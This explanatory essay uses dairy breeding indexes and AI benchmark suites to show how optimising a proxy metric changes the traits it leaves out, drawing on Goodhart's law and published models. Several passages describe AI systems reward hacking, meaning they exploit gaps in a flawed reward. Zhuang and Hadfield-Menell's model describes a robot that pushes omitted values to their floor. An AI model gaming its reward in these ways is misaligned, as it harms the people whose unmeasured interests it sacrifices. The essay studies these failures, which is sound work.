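# Proxy metrics and the side effects they leave out: selection indexes, retrospective tests and AI benchmark suites

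## What is a proxy metric, and what does it mean for one to leave something out?

A proxy metric is a quantity people measure and use to choose among candidates, in place of what they want. For example, a dairy breeder might rank bulls by how much milk their daughters give. The breeder also needs those daughters to conceive, since a cow gives milk only after calving, but the ranking leaves out conception.

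A software company that keeps whichever version of a page draws the most clicks and a firm that buys the AI system with the highest average on a set of tests are in the same position. Their scores measure only part of what they care about. Acting on a score can also change what it leaves out, as happened to fertility in US dairy herds over decades of breeding for yield, and people who watch only the score will be slow to notice.

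### Targets, traits and indexes

The target is everything the decision-maker wants from the choice, including whatever is hard to measure. A trait is any property of a candidate that matters to the target or that somebody can measure: milk yield is a trait of a cow, and accuracy at arithmetic is a trait of an AI system. Many proxy metrics combine several traits into an index, which multiplies each measured trait by a weight and adds up the results:

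index = (weight 1 × trait 1) + (weight 2 × trait 2) + …

An omitted trait is one that matters to the target but has no weight in this sum. The three bulls below are invented. Each trait figure is the average for a bull's daughters, in points above or below the average cow. The breeder's index is twice the milk figure plus the protein figure. The breeder's target also includes twice the fertility figure.

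| Bull | Milk | Protein | Fertility (omitted) | Index: 2 × milk + protein | Target: index + 2 × fertility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +10 | +4 | −6 | 24 | 12 |
| B | +8 | +5 | 0 | 21 | 21 |
| C | +5 | +6 | +2 | 16 | 20 |

A ranks first on the index but last on the target, where B beats C by one point. C's daughters are the most fertile, so putting the omitted trait back does not mean picking the bull that is best at it. B scores highest at these weights because his daughters give nearly as much milk as A's and conceive as readily as the average cow.

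If the breeder follows the index and uses A, the next generation will be less fertile. This drop is a side effect, which is a change in an omitted trait caused by optimising the index. Leaving a trait out does not always cause a side effect. If fertility were unrelated to milk, the high-index bulls would have ordinary fertility on average, and the breeder would only have passed over some good animals. A predictable side effect requires a link between the omitted trait and the traits the index weights. Geneticists call the resulting change a correlated response. The table shows such a link, since milk rises and fertility falls from C to B to A.

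### Why traits go missing

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, explain that people may replace a goal with a proxy because the goal takes too long to compute, is hard to describe, or isn't exactly known. In their example, nobody can express a scientist's quality as a number, so institutions look at the impact of the scientist's work instead. Impact is also hard to measure, so they end up counting citations, and each substitution can leave something out.

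Particular traits are often left out for more mundane reasons. A farm has to weigh the milk it sells, but a failed insemination enters the records only if somebody writes it down, and breeders cannot include an unrecorded trait in an index. Other traits are slow or expensive to measure. A breeder learns how long a cow lives only when she dies, and by then her sire may have hundreds of younger daughters.

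Convenience influences AI tests in a similar way. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how such tests fail, reports that 27% of the benchmarks in one large review relied at least partly on convenience sampling, or choosing test items because they were easy to get.

If the weights in an index are sums of money, the index also leaves out any trait that no buyer pays for, because that trait gets a weight of zero even if it matters to the farmer or the cow. Other traits are missing because nobody thought of them. These are the hardest to add, because more record-keeping or a larger budget only helps with traits that somebody has already named.

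### Noise and gaming are different problems

A proxy can also fail because the measurements are noisy. Suppose A's figure of +10 for milk came from only five daughters. Some of it is probably luck, and records from another hundred daughters would bring it closer to the truth. Those records wouldn't fix the omission of fertility, because they would still measure only milk. A rough way to tell the two problems apart is to collect more of the same data and see whether the error shrinks. *EvalSafetyGap* makes a similar point about AI tests, which can return the same score every time and still systematically leave out some of what their users want to know. Measurement specialists call this a question of content validity, meaning whether the tasks cover the relevant domain.

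El-Mhamdi and Hoang write the measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the true goal and ξ is the discrepancy between them. For most of their analysis they assume that ξ is independent of G, which describes luck reasonably well but describes an omitted trait poorly. In the table, ξ is the index minus the target, which comes to +12 for A, 0 for B and −4 for C, or exactly −2 times fertility. Fertility is part of the goal, so the discrepancy depends on something the breeder wants, and the index overrates bulls whose daughters struggle to conceive.

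Gaming requires a person or a system that responds to the score. The owner of a bull might report only his best daughters, for example. But an honest breeder with perfect records can still cause a side effect, because the daughters' fertility is low whether or not anyone is trying to cheat. Omission also makes gaming easier, since a seller whose income depends on milk figures can spend less on whatever the figures leave out.

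### Goodhart's law

Discussions of bad metrics often cite Goodhart's law, named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who advised the Bank of England. Goodhart (1997), in *Whither Now?*, traced the law to his work at the Bank around 1970, which had found a fairly stable link between the amount of money people hold, their incomes and interest rates. The Bank used this finding as one argument for ending direct controls on bank lending, because a stable link would mean that interest rates were enough to keep the money supply in check.

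The controls ended in 1971. Over the next two years broad money, a measure that includes interest-bearing deposits, grew far faster than the link implied. Critics blamed lax policy, but Goodhart attributed much of the growth to the change of regime itself, because banks had begun to compete for deposits with better interest rates. He was intrigued that similar relationships broke down in most developed countries at about that time, and that the worst failure was almost always in the measure of money that the central bank had chosen as its main indicator.

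He turned this into what he called a "jocular footnote" in a paper for a conference in Sydney in July 1975, which the Reserve Bank of Australia lists as the first reference to the law. He wrote that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..." Shorter versions came later. Hoskin (1996), in *The ‘awful idea of accountability’*, put it as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, in a 1997 paper on audit in British universities, gave it the form that El-Mhamdi and Hoang think is the best known: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

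Neither wording fits the bull example very well. Goodhart's sentence is about a regularity that collapses, but the breeder gets into trouble because the link between milk and fertility holds, so choosing for one trait reliably changes the other. The popular wording is about a measure that stops working, but milk yield remains an excellent measure of milk after the breeder adopts it as a target, although it never measured everything the breeder wanted.

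### Four variants, and where omission fits

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) is the most widely used attempt to clarify the law. It says a Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse, and it distinguishes four kinds.

Regressional Goodhart is the simplest variant. A score equals the goal plus some noise, so the candidate with the top score probably has both real merit and some luck, and will turn out worse than the score suggests. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of agents, gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone. Manheim and Garrabrant say that this effect is unavoidable with any inexact measure, while *Embedded Agency* treats it as the easiest variant to beat. These claims are compatible because someone who knows roughly how much luck to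 expect can mark down the top scores, which corrects the forecast but doesn't make the winner any better.

The harm from regressional Goodhart depends on how often very large errors occur. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that when errors follow a bell curve, the proxy still correlates with the goal among the highest scorers, though the correlation weakens as selection narrows. When errors follow a power law, enormous errors are rare but common enough to matter, and the correlation among the highest scorers can turn negative, so that pushing the proxy further harms the goal. They call this strong Goodhart, and use weak Goodhart for cases where further pushing is merely useless. By their rule of thumb for the power-law case, a proxy with an overall correlation of 0.9 with the goal (1 would be perfect) is too weak for selecting a group narrower than about the top 49%. Safely selecting only the top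 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995.

In extremal Goodhart, optimisation pushes the proxy outside the range where anyone has observed its relationship to the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant use the example of wind speed, which changes with height differently near the ground than above the atmospheric boundary layer. A rule learned at low altitude gives the wrong answer higher up.

Causal Goodhart occurs when an intervention changes the relationship between a proxy and the goal. A developer may build windmills where a model predicts strong wind, but enough windmills will alter the wind. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which studies what happens when AI developers optimize a learned score too far, gives a simpler example. Suppose long answers tend to be good because informative people write at length. A system that learns to produce length for its own sake will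 write longer answers that are no better.

Adversarial Goodhart is the gaming described above, in which an agent with different goals exploits the metric. The usual example is a possibly untrue story that the authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so people began to breed them.

This scheme has no separate category for omission. The closest is a sub-case that Manheim and Garrabrant call an ignored additional cause, where the goal depends on several factors and the metric is related to only some of them. They say that this makes regressional Goodhart worse if the missing factor behaves like ordinary noise, and otherwise produces one of the extremal effects. They do not discuss a missing factor that gets steadily worse as the metric improves, which is the case that matters most for the bulls.

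Still, their general definition of the regressional variant covers omission. They say that anyone who selects on a proxy also selects for the difference between the proxy and the goal. That difference is luck in their simple model but infertility in the table, so a breeder who selects on the index also selects for infertility. Omission can make the other variants worse, but it does not require extreme values or anyone gaming the proxy.

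*Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) credits Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell with formalising the intuition that leaving some of our preferences out of an AI system's goal can be catastrophic once the system uses resources optimally.

### AI models and benchmark suites

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. The models discussed here are mostly language models, which take in text and produce text. Developers set the numbers by training the model. Software gives it examples, scores its output, adjusts the numbers slightly to raise the score, and repeats this many times.

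A benchmark, used to find out what a finished model can do, is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, describes these tasks and scores as measurable proxies for a model's capabilities. A benchmark suite is a set of benchmarks whose results appear together, and a composite score reduces the suite to one number, often by averaging. The composite is therefore an index in the same sense as the breeder's. If it is a plain average of ten benchmarks, each has a weight of one tenth, and any ability that none of them tests has a weight of zero.

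Capabilities are also harder to measure than litres of milk. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) calls a capability a construct, a theoretical quantity that, unlike a person's height, nobody can measure directly. Researchers therefore check whether tests of the same thing agree. Scores on two mathematics benchmarks should correlate more closely with each other than either does with scores on a geography quiz. If every test correlates equally well with every other, it is hard to argue that the mathematics tests measure anything specifically mathematical. These checks can only compare scores that exist, so a suite could pass them all and still not test whether a model admits that it does not know something.

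### Selecting on a score and training on it

A buyer who compares ten finished models and takes the one with the best composite score is selecting. Manheim and Garrabrant describe selection as setting a threshold and keeping every candidate that scores above it. Selection doesn't change the candidates, so even a bad choice can be no worse than the worst model on the list.

Training on a score removes that floor, because it changes the candidate and can produce behaviour that no model on the original list showed. It also makes causal Goodhart possible, which requires somebody to intervene. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a teacher who drills students in general test-taking skills. Scores go up, but scores on two different tests may become less closely related. The AI literature calls one result of training on a flawed score reward hacking. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria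 and Johns, 2026) describes how developers specify a reward that favours the wrong behaviour, and the system learns to exploit the gap between that reward and the one they meant.

Breeding falls between the two. Picking a bull from a catalogue is selection and doesn't change the bull. But his daughters become the mothers of the next generation, and the breeder picks from that generation using the same index. Manheim and Garrabrant mention evolution as a special form of selection because what survives one round determines what is likely to appear in the next. After enough rounds, the herd can contain cows unlike any the breeder started with.

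## How does optimising an index change the traits it omits?

Breeders choose which animals to mate before they see the offspring, so they use formulas to predict how much a round of selection will change each trait. The formulas apply equally to traits the breeder ignores.

### From one trait to two

The simplest forecast is the breeder's equation:

R = h² × S

The selection differential, S, is how far the chosen parents exceed the average of their herd. The response, R, is how far their offspring exceed that average. The heritability, h², is the share of the variation among animals that comes from differences they can pass on.

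*Genetic change of multiple traits* (van der Werf's lecture notes, 2005) gives the example of cattle weight at weaning, which has a standard deviation of 17 kg and a heritability of 0.40. If the breeder keeps the heaviest 38% of the animals, these parents will average one standard deviation, or 17 kg, above the herd. Their calves should average 0.40 × 17 = 6.8 kg above it. The other 10.2 kg of the parents' advantage came from good pasture and other luck that calves do not inherit.

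The selection intensity, i, is the number of standard deviations by which the selected parents exceed the herd average. It is 1.0 when breeders keep the top 38%, about 1.76 for the top 10% and about 2.67 for the top 1%.

Selecting on weight also changes other traits. The correlated response of a second trait is:

CR = i × h₁ × r × σ₂

Here h₁ is the square root of the first trait's heritability, and i × h₁ is how far the parents' breeding values for that trait exceed the average, in standard deviations. The genetic correlation, r, is the fraction of this advantage that carries over to the second trait, and σ₂, the standard deviation of the second trait's breeding values, converts the result into that trait's units. In van der Werf's example, the second trait is feed intake, with a genetic correlation of 0.5 and a σ₂ of 1 kg a day. The calves will therefore eat 1.0 × √0.40 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.32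 kg more a day, even if the breeder ignores feed intake when selecting the parents.

This formula uses the correlation between breeding values. That can differ greatly from the correlation a farmer sees in the barn, which reflects both genetic and environmental causes. Rauw, Kanis and colleagues (1998), in *Undesirable side effects of selection for high production efficiency in farm animals*, warn that the visible correlation does not determine the size or the sign of the genetic one.

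In the Israeli dairy herd, for example, *Breeding Dairy Cattle for Female Fertility and Production* (Weller, Gershoni and Ezra, 2022) estimated a genetic correlation of −0.38 between protein yield and conception status in a cow's first lactation. Conception status is a measure of fertility, calculated as 100 divided by the number of inseminations a cow needs to conceive. Its heritability is only 0.05, against 0.45 for protein yield, so genes contribute √0.45 × √0.05 × −0.38, or about −0.06, to the correlation between the cows' records. Environmental causes add almost nothing. A farmer comparing cows with high and low protein yields would therefore see hardly any difference in how readily they conceive, and might wrongly conclude that selecting for protein would not reduce fertility.

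On these estimates, selecting cows on one protein record each lowers conception status by about 2.0 points per unit of selection intensity, while selecting directly on one conception record each raises it by only about 1.8 points. The side effect is larger than the deliberate effect because a protein record is a much better guide to a cow's genes than a conception record is.

### The Smith–Hazel index

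Breeders usually select on several traits at once, and the standard way to combine them began in taxonomy. According to Lin (1978), R. A. Fisher devised a statistical function in 1936 to tell species apart, Smith adapted it the same year to choose among plant lines, and Hazel extended it to individual animals in 1943.

Kempthorne and Nordskog (1959) note in *Restricted Selection Indices* that Smith's argument for plants needs essentially no genetic theory, because it covers varieties that reproduce themselves unchanged. Hazel needed some genetics for animals because he wanted to choose parents, which pass on only half of their breeding value to each offspring. A buyer comparing finished AI models is in Smith's position, since the buyer gets the model they choose.

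To build an index, Hazel (1943), in *The genetic basis for constructing selection indexes*, required the economic value of each trait, its standard deviation and heritability, and both the visible and the genetic correlation between every pair of traits. Given these, the best weights are:

b = P⁻¹Ga

The list a holds the value the breeder places on one more unit of each trait. The table G holds the covariances between the measurements and the breeding values, and P holds the variances and covariances of the measurements. Multiplying G by a gives each measurement's covariance with overall merit. Multiplying the result by the inverse of P removes the overlap between measurements, so the index doesn't count the same information twice. With a single trait, the formula reduces to that trait's heritability. If the breeder knows every breeding value exactly, P equals G and the weights equal a.

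In other cases, the index weights can differ greatly from the values the breeder places on the traits. Suppose van der Werf's cattle breeder wants heavier calves and is indifferent to feed intake. The best index is then 0.38 × weight + 0.69 × feed intake. Feed intake counts positively because cattle that eat more tend to carry genes for growth. A reader who saw only these weights would wrongly conclude that the breeder wants cattle that eat more.

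Once the breeder has chosen the weights, this formula forecasts the change in every trait:

response = i × Gb / √(b′Pb)

In the formula for the response to selection, the denominator is the standard deviation of the index. The numerator has one entry for each trait, which is the sum of each index weight times the covariance between the measurement it applies to and that trait's breeding value. An omitted trait has a weight of zero, but its covariances with the weighted traits are usually not zero, so selecting on the index usually changes it too.

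A trait can increase even when the breeder penalises it. In another of van der Werf's cases, the breeder values each kilogram of weight at +1 and each daily kilogram of feed at −4. The best index becomes 0.331 × weight − 0.218 × feed intake, and one unit of selection intensity adds 6.68 kg of weight and 0.28 kg of daily feed. Feed intake still rises despite its negative weight in the index, though by less than the roughly 0.4 kg it gained when the breeder was indifferent to it. The breeder still benefits, because the extra weight is worth more than the extra feed costs at those values.

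### Yield and fertility, worked in full

Suppose a breeder knows the breeding values for two traits, yield and fertility, perfectly. Both traits are measured in standard deviations, and their genetic correlation is −0.4, close to the Israeli estimate. The index is yield + w × fertility.

With perfect knowledge, P and G are the same matrix, with ones on the diagonal and −0.4 elsewhere. The numerator of the response is 1 − 0.4w for yield and w − 0.4 for fertility. The standard deviation of the index is √(1 − 0.8w + w²).

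| Weight on fertility, w | Numerator: yield | Numerator: fertility | SD of index | Yield response | Fertility response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | −0.40 | 1.000 | +1.00 | −0.40 |
| 0.2 | 0.92 | −0.20 | 0.938 | +0.98 | −0.21 |
| 0.4 | 0.84 | 0.00 | 0.917 | +0.92 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.095 | +0.55 | +0.55 |

When fertility has no weight in the index (w = 0), it falls by 0.40 standard deviations for every unit of selection intensity. At w = 0.2 it still falls by 0.21, because selection for yield lowers fertility more than fertility's own weight raises it. Fertility stops falling only at w = 0.4, where yield rises by 0.92 instead of 1.00, a gain about 8% smaller.

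The yield gain lost by protecting fertility depends on the correlation between the two traits. For any negative correlation r, a weight of −r on fertility is just enough to hold it steady, and the yield response is then √(1 − r²). This protection loses 2% of the yield gain when the correlation is −0.2 and 40% when it is −0.8.

The first increase in protection sacrifices the least yield. Raising w from 0 to 0.2 gives up 2% of the yield gain and removes almost half of the fertility loss. A breeder can therefore set the weights slightly wrong, hardly notice a difference in the main result, and still do much more damage to a secondary trait.

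A review of Australia's national dairy index considered whether to weight each trait's estimated breeding value by its economic value alone or to correct the weights for genetic correlations. *Index weights or Economic Values for a dairy index* (van der Werf, 2014) gives an example with two traits that have equal and opposite economic values and a genetic correlation of 0.5, where the second trait is hard to measure. Weighting by economic value alone delivers 99.2% of the best possible total response, but the wanted trait rises 11% more than under the corrected weights, and the unwanted side effect is 40% larger.

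A breeder can make the correction even for a trait that nobody measures, if its relationship to the measured traits is known. Suppose a kilogram of protein is worth $6 and takes half a unit of feed to produce, at $4 a unit. A breeder without feed records should then value the protein at $4. An index that left out feed but kept the full $6 would credit cows with the $2 that the farmer spends on feed.

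### The forecast for a real index

Weller and colleagues applied the response formula to the nine-trait index that Israel adopted in 2019. They forecast ten years of change, then compared the forecast with the genetic trends in cows born from 2008 to 2016.

Milk volume has no weight in this index, but it was forecast to rise by 1,073 kg because cows that produce more fat and protein usually produce more milk. Conception status accounts for 13.5% of the index's emphasis but was forecast to gain only 0.3 points. According to the published weights and covariances, the weights on fat and protein would lower conception status by 4.39 points over the ten years. The weight on conception itself would raise it by 2.93 points, and the weights on other traits, mainly the length of a cow's productive life and the health of her udder, would raise it by another 1.75. Nearly all of the emphasis on fertility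 therefore goes to offsetting the decline caused by selecting for fat and protein, much as at w = 0.4 in the table.

Eight of the nine traits changed in the forecast direction. Milk volume rose by 699 kg and conception status by 1.91 points. Stillbirth, which the index penalises, was forecast to improve slightly but got slightly worse. It accounts for only 1.2% of the index's emphasis.

Weller and colleagues set the selection intensity to make the forecast's total economic gain equal the actual gain, so the close match between those totals is not evidence for the theory. Comparing individual traits is a fairer test, although the cows came from matings under earlier versions of the index. Actual selection never follows the published index exactly, which plausibly explains some of the gaps between the forecast and actual changes. Farmers preferred bulls whose daughters gave concentrated milk,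 because their quotas were in litres but they were paid for fat and protein. They also favoured fertile bulls, and natural selection favours fertility too.

The formula also treats its inputs as fixed and known. Lin lists changes in the parameters as selection proceeds, and sampling errors in their estimates, among the main limits of index theory. Both are serious for the correlation between protein and fertility, which Weller and colleagues, in a second analysis, estimated at −0.34 in a cow's first lactation but only −0.12 in her third. Rauw and colleagues, citing a standard textbook, add that estimates of genetic correlations are seldom precise and can differ between populations. A forecast for an omitted trait should therefore have wider error bars than one for the trait under selection, and a trait that nobody records has no estimate.

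### Where negative correlations come from

The immediate causes of genetic correlations are pleiotropy, in which one gene affects several traits, and linkage, in which separate genes lie so close together on a chromosome that offspring tend to inherit them together. Pleiotropy often has a simple physical explanation. Rauw and colleagues describe turkeys bred for muscle, whose males became so heavy that they injured the hens' backs when mating. Breeders switched entirely to artificial insemination, which let them keep selecting for weight.

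Neither cause explains why so many of the correlations with production are unfavourable. One answer is that an animal has limited resources. J. M. Rendel suggested in 1963 that two traits drawing on the same supply of energy are positively correlated when the supply grows, because both benefit, and negatively correlated when it is limited, because they compete. Later researchers developed this into the resource allocation theory, in which growth, reproduction, movement and the response to disease all draw on the same limited resources.

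Rauw and colleagues infer that traits outside the breeding goal will probably be the first to lose resources. An animal that grows faster at the expense of its immune system still ranks high on an index that doesn't include disease, but it would lose some of its advantage if the faster growth came at the expense of a trait in the index.

Their evidence from poultry fits this account. An outbreak of the bacterial disease erysipelas killed 11.8% of turkeys from a line selected for weight at 16 weeks, but only 1.6% of an unselected line. In another comparison, 9.7% of a 1991 commercial strain of meat chickens died by 42 days of age, compared with 2.2% of a strain dating from 1957. The two chicken strains came from different populations, so ancestry may explain some of that gap. These figures cannot confirm the theory, because genes that promote growth and also directly weaken immunity would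 produce the same pattern even if growth and immunity did not compete for resources. Rauw and colleagues call for more research on how animals divide their resources.

If the theory is right, the genetic correlation between two traits depends on the environment. In the tropics, where there is heat, more disease and poorer feed, high-yielding Western dairy breeds cannot reach their potential yield and also stay healthy and fertile. A breeder who estimates the correlation on well-fed farms may therefore underestimate the side effects elsewhere.

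Selection itself can also create negative correlations between traits. Weller and colleagues attribute this argument to the geneticist Douglas Falconer, who made it in 1960. Suppose some gene variants raise both yield and fertility, while others raise yield but lower fertility. If a breeder selects for both traits, the variants that raise both will spread quickly. Once every animal carries them, the remaining differences between animals come from the variants that raise yield but lower fertility, so the correlation becomes more negative even though each gene's effect is unchanged.

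Thirty years of Israeli records show no sign of this. The correlation between protein and conception status was −0.38 in cows born from 1988 to 1997, −0.37 in the next decade and −0.38 from 2008 to 2016. This is weak evidence against Falconer because the period covers only about six generations. Conception status was also added to the index in 2000, so breeders formally selected for both traits for about half of the period.

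The same study looked for the correlation in the DNA. Across 31,744 genetic markers, a marker's effect on protein did not predict its effect on conception. If many genes pushed the two traits in opposite directions, the marker effects should show some correlation. But the fertility analysis had only about 1,600 bulls and found no marker with a statistically significant effect, so noise could easily hide such a correlation.

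### When more optimisation makes things worse

Under the response formula, a helpful index stays helpful however strongly the breeder selects. Doubling the selection intensity doubles every response, losses as well as gains. Suppose the target is yield + v × fertility and the breeder selects on yield alone. Each unit of intensity raises yield by 1 and lowers fertility by 0.4, so the target changes by 1 − 0.4v. If fertility matters as much as yield (v = 1), the target rises by 0.6 per unit. If v = 3, it falls by 0.2 per unit, so selection is harmful from the first round.

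The target can rise at first and fall later only if further gains in yield become less valuable or each one brings a larger loss in something else. Both are likely in practice, since a farmer can cope with a small drop in fertility but not with a herd that no longer replaces itself.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this turning point. A person cares about several traits of the world and always wants more of each. Resources are limited, so the traits cannot all rise indefinitely, and each has a floor below which it cannot fall. The person gives a robot a proxy that includes only some of the traits, and the robot keeps changing the world until the proxy is as high as it can go. The person does not intervene and knows nothing about the robot's behaviour except that it will raise the proxy.

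Their example is a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the target is the sum of the four. Because resources are limited, the squares of the four values cannot add up to more than 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement. The starting values and the floor of zero in the table below are invented.

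| Stage | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Best point | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Back to the starting value | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

Optimising the proxy helps at first, because revenue and engagement start out low. Once the target peaks, every further gain in the proxy lowers it. The target falls faster near the end, where the last 1% of improvement in the proxy takes it from 16 to about 14. Someone watching only the proxy would miss this decline, because the proxy improves steadily throughout.

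Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem is that the robot can stop optimising only once every omitted trait has reached its floor. If an omitted trait were still above its floor, the robot could lower it a little, use the freed resources to raise a trait in the proxy, and get a higher score.

A breeder who selects for yield changes only traits that are genetically correlated with yield, so an uncorrelated trait is safe even if the index omits it. The robot, by contrast, can make any trade-off that the resource limit allows. Once that limit binds, every omitted trait is at risk, whether or not it was previously correlated with the proxy.

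Their second theorem shows that the loss is certain under two conditions. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Second, some omitted trait must have a sufficiently low floor. Optimising any incomplete proxy will then eventually take the target below any given level, including its starting level. The first condition typically holds because of diminishing returns, since each further unit of a trait is worth less or uses up more resources.

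The theorem guarantees a loss only if the floor on an omitted trait is low enough for its fall to outweigh the gains elsewhere. Trust in a news source or the safety of a reactor may be able to fall that far, but many traits cannot. If the recommendation system starts with all four traits at 1, for example, most of its resources are idle and the target starts at 4. Optimising the incomplete proxy raises the target to 14.14, so the designers are better off than with no optimisation, although they could have reached 20.

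Theorem 3 describes when an incomplete proxy helps. It uses sensitivity, which is how much the target gains from putting one more unit of resources into a trait. In the example, sensitivity is 1 divided by twice the trait's current value. At the start it is 0.5 for revenue and engagement but only 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so moving resources from the second pair to the first raises the target. At the best point all four sensitivities are 0.1, so moving resources between traits no longer helps.

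By the theorem, any increase in the proxy also improves the target if the proxy consists of the traits with the highest sensitivities, the optimiser is efficient, and the world stays close enough to where it started. An efficient optimiser never changes traits more than its proxy score requires. Without this assumption, the optimiser might ruin an omitted trait for a negligible gain, and the person's only safe choice would be to switch it off immediately.

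If the person updates the proxy often enough, always switching to the traits that are currently most sensitive, the improvement can continue for longer. But this requires comparing the sensitivities of all the traits, including any left out because they couldn't be measured or nobody thought of them. Theorem 3 also doesn't specify how far the safe region extends, so a designer can't use it to decide when to stop.

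Other assumptions are too pessimistic. Few optimisers push a proxy to its absolute maximum, people usually notice severe side effects and intervene, and some traits improve together. The model is best read as a description of what happens if none of these things limits the harm.

### When extreme scores are mostly error

Unlike the resource model, El-Mhamdi and Hoang's model of a goal plus a discrepancy includes luck, and it gives a different reason why optimisation can backfire. Their theorems cover several combinations of distributions. In all but the last row of this table, the discrepancy is independent of the goal.

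| True goal | Discrepancy | What happens as selection narrows to the highest scores |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded | Exponential | The goal stops improving, and its correlation with the score is zero |
| Bell curve | Bell curve | The goal keeps improving, while the correlation shrinks very slowly |
| Bounded | Power law | The goal improves, then falls back to the average of unselected candidates |
| Power law with a much heavier tail than the discrepancy | Power law | The correlation approaches 1 |
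| Power law with a much lighter tail than the discrepancy | Power law | The correlation turns negative |
| Unbounded below | Heaviest tail where the goal is worst | The goal can become infinitely bad |

The tail of a distribution describes how quickly extreme values become rare. The tail of the luck distribution affects how far lucky candidates overshoot the pass mark. Suppose the pass mark is 10. A good candidate with a true value of 1 needs at least 9 points of luck to pass, and a bad one with a true value of 0 needs at least 10. If luck follows an exponential distribution, the average overshoot is the same however much luck a candidate needed, so good and bad candidates who pass have the same average score.

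Under a power law, the overshoot grows with the amount of luck required. For one typical power law, it averages half that amount. Good candidates who pass then average 10 + 4.5 = 14.5, while bad ones average 10 + 5 = 15. Among those above the pass mark, a higher score therefore suggests a worse candidate.

If a score's overall correlation with the goal is 0.99 and the distributions are bell curves, El-Mhamdi and Hoang's approximation implies that the score remains a good guide until selection narrows to about one candidate in 50 billion. With power-law errors and the same correlation, their rule of thumb is to select no group narrower than the top 14%.

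Even so, a negative correlation among the highest scorers doesn't always mean that selection did harm overall. When the goal is bounded and the discrepancy follows a power law, extreme selection does no worse on average than picking at random, though it loses the gains that more moderate selection would have kept. It can do worse than random only if the discrepancy depends on the goal, as in the last row of the table.

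Omitted traits create that dependence, as they did with the bulls, so most of these theorems do not apply to them directly. El-Mhamdi and Hoang acknowledge the problem and call their discussion of real algorithms speculative. In their simulation, a recommendation algorithm gradually changes what its user likes, and the score used to choose the algorithm underestimates how addictive the content is. Although the score had a correlation of 0.8 with the true goal across 100,000 candidate algorithms, the candidate with the highest score achieved only 986 on the true goal, compared with 56,539 for the best candidate.

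In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) draw a much stronger conclusion from this mathematics. They argue that developers of general-purpose AI cannot show that their errors have the narrow properties needed for a good outcome, or know in advance where further optimisation will start to do harm. They therefore treat harmful over-optimisation as the plausible default and call for a limit on how far developers optimise such systems.

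Their second premise is reasonable, because locating the turning point would require measuring the goal that the proxy replaces. The step to a default is weaker, because being unable to rule out heavy tails is not evidence of them, and the breeding examples show that some proxies have quite predictable errors. The argument for a limit has to rest on how bad the worst outcome would be, since the theorems do not establish how likely it is.

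### People who divide their effort

When the candidates are people, they can respond to the score by changing what they do. The standard economic analysis is a model that Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published in 1991. In the model, an employee divides effort among several tasks, and the employer can measure the results of only some of them. The employer pays a salary plus a bonus for measured results, knowing that the employee will then divide effort to their own advantage.

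Suppose a teacher is content to work 40 hours a week for a fixed salary and has no strong preference about how to spend them. If the school asks for 20 hours on exam preparation and 20 on encouraging curiosity, the teacher will comply. If the school then adds a bonus for exam results, only exam preparation earns extra money. Both tasks are equally tiring, so the teacher has a reason to move all 40 hours to exam preparation, even if the bonus is small and the exam measures exactly what it is supposed to measure.

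Holmström and Milgrom concluded that the best bonus can be zero, even for an easily measured task, if a bonus would draw too much effort away from something important that the employer cannot measure. This may explain why so many jobs pay a fixed salary even when part of the output is easy to count.

The result depends on the tasks competing for effort. If preparing students for the exam also made it easier to interest them in the subject, a bonus for exam results would encourage both, just as a positive genetic correlation lets a breeder improve a trait without selecting for it. The result also depends on the employee being willing to do some useful work without a bonus. Many teachers are, because they care about their students or take pride in the job. The robot in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model has no such motive, so it does nothing when its proxy is withdrawn.

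## What happened to dairy cows bred for yield?

Between 1964 and 2004, the average US Holstein cow's annual milk yield rose from 6,309 kg to 11,324 kg. By the end of that period, cows also took about 30 days longer to conceive, as Ma, Sonstegard and colleagues (2019) report in *Genome changes due to artificial selection in U.S. Holstein cattle*. Breeders had selected mainly for yield, and until 2003 no US bull had an official evaluation for the fertility of his daughters.

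The response formula predicts this pattern when a trait left out of selection has a negative genetic correlation with yield. eXtension's *Impact of Genetic Selection on Female Fertility*, a review for farmers and their advisers, puts the genetic correlation between yield and fertility at −0.31 in the United States, close to the Israeli estimate. But farms also changed how they fed, housed and inseminated their cows over those decades, so the two trends alone do not establish that breeding caused the loss of fertility.

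### What the indexes rewarded

The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) published its first economic index for dairy cattle in 1971. *Selection on Net Merit to Improve Lifetime Profit* (VanRaden, 2004) describes it as an estimate of gross income from a cow's milk and fat. USDA added protein in 1977. In 1994 it introduced net merit, an index that subtracted the cost of the extra feed that high-yielding cows eat and included two new traits, productive life and somatic cell score. Productive life is how long a cow stays in the milking herd. Somatic cell score measures the number of cells in her milk, and a high score is a sign of udder infection. In August 2003 USDA added pregnancy rate, the percentage of non-pregnant cows that conceive in each 21-day period.

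The table shows each trait's percentage share of the total emphasis, whether the index rewards the trait or penalises it.

| Trait | 1971 | 1977 | 1994 | 2000 | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milk volume | 52 | 27 | 6 | 5 | 0 |
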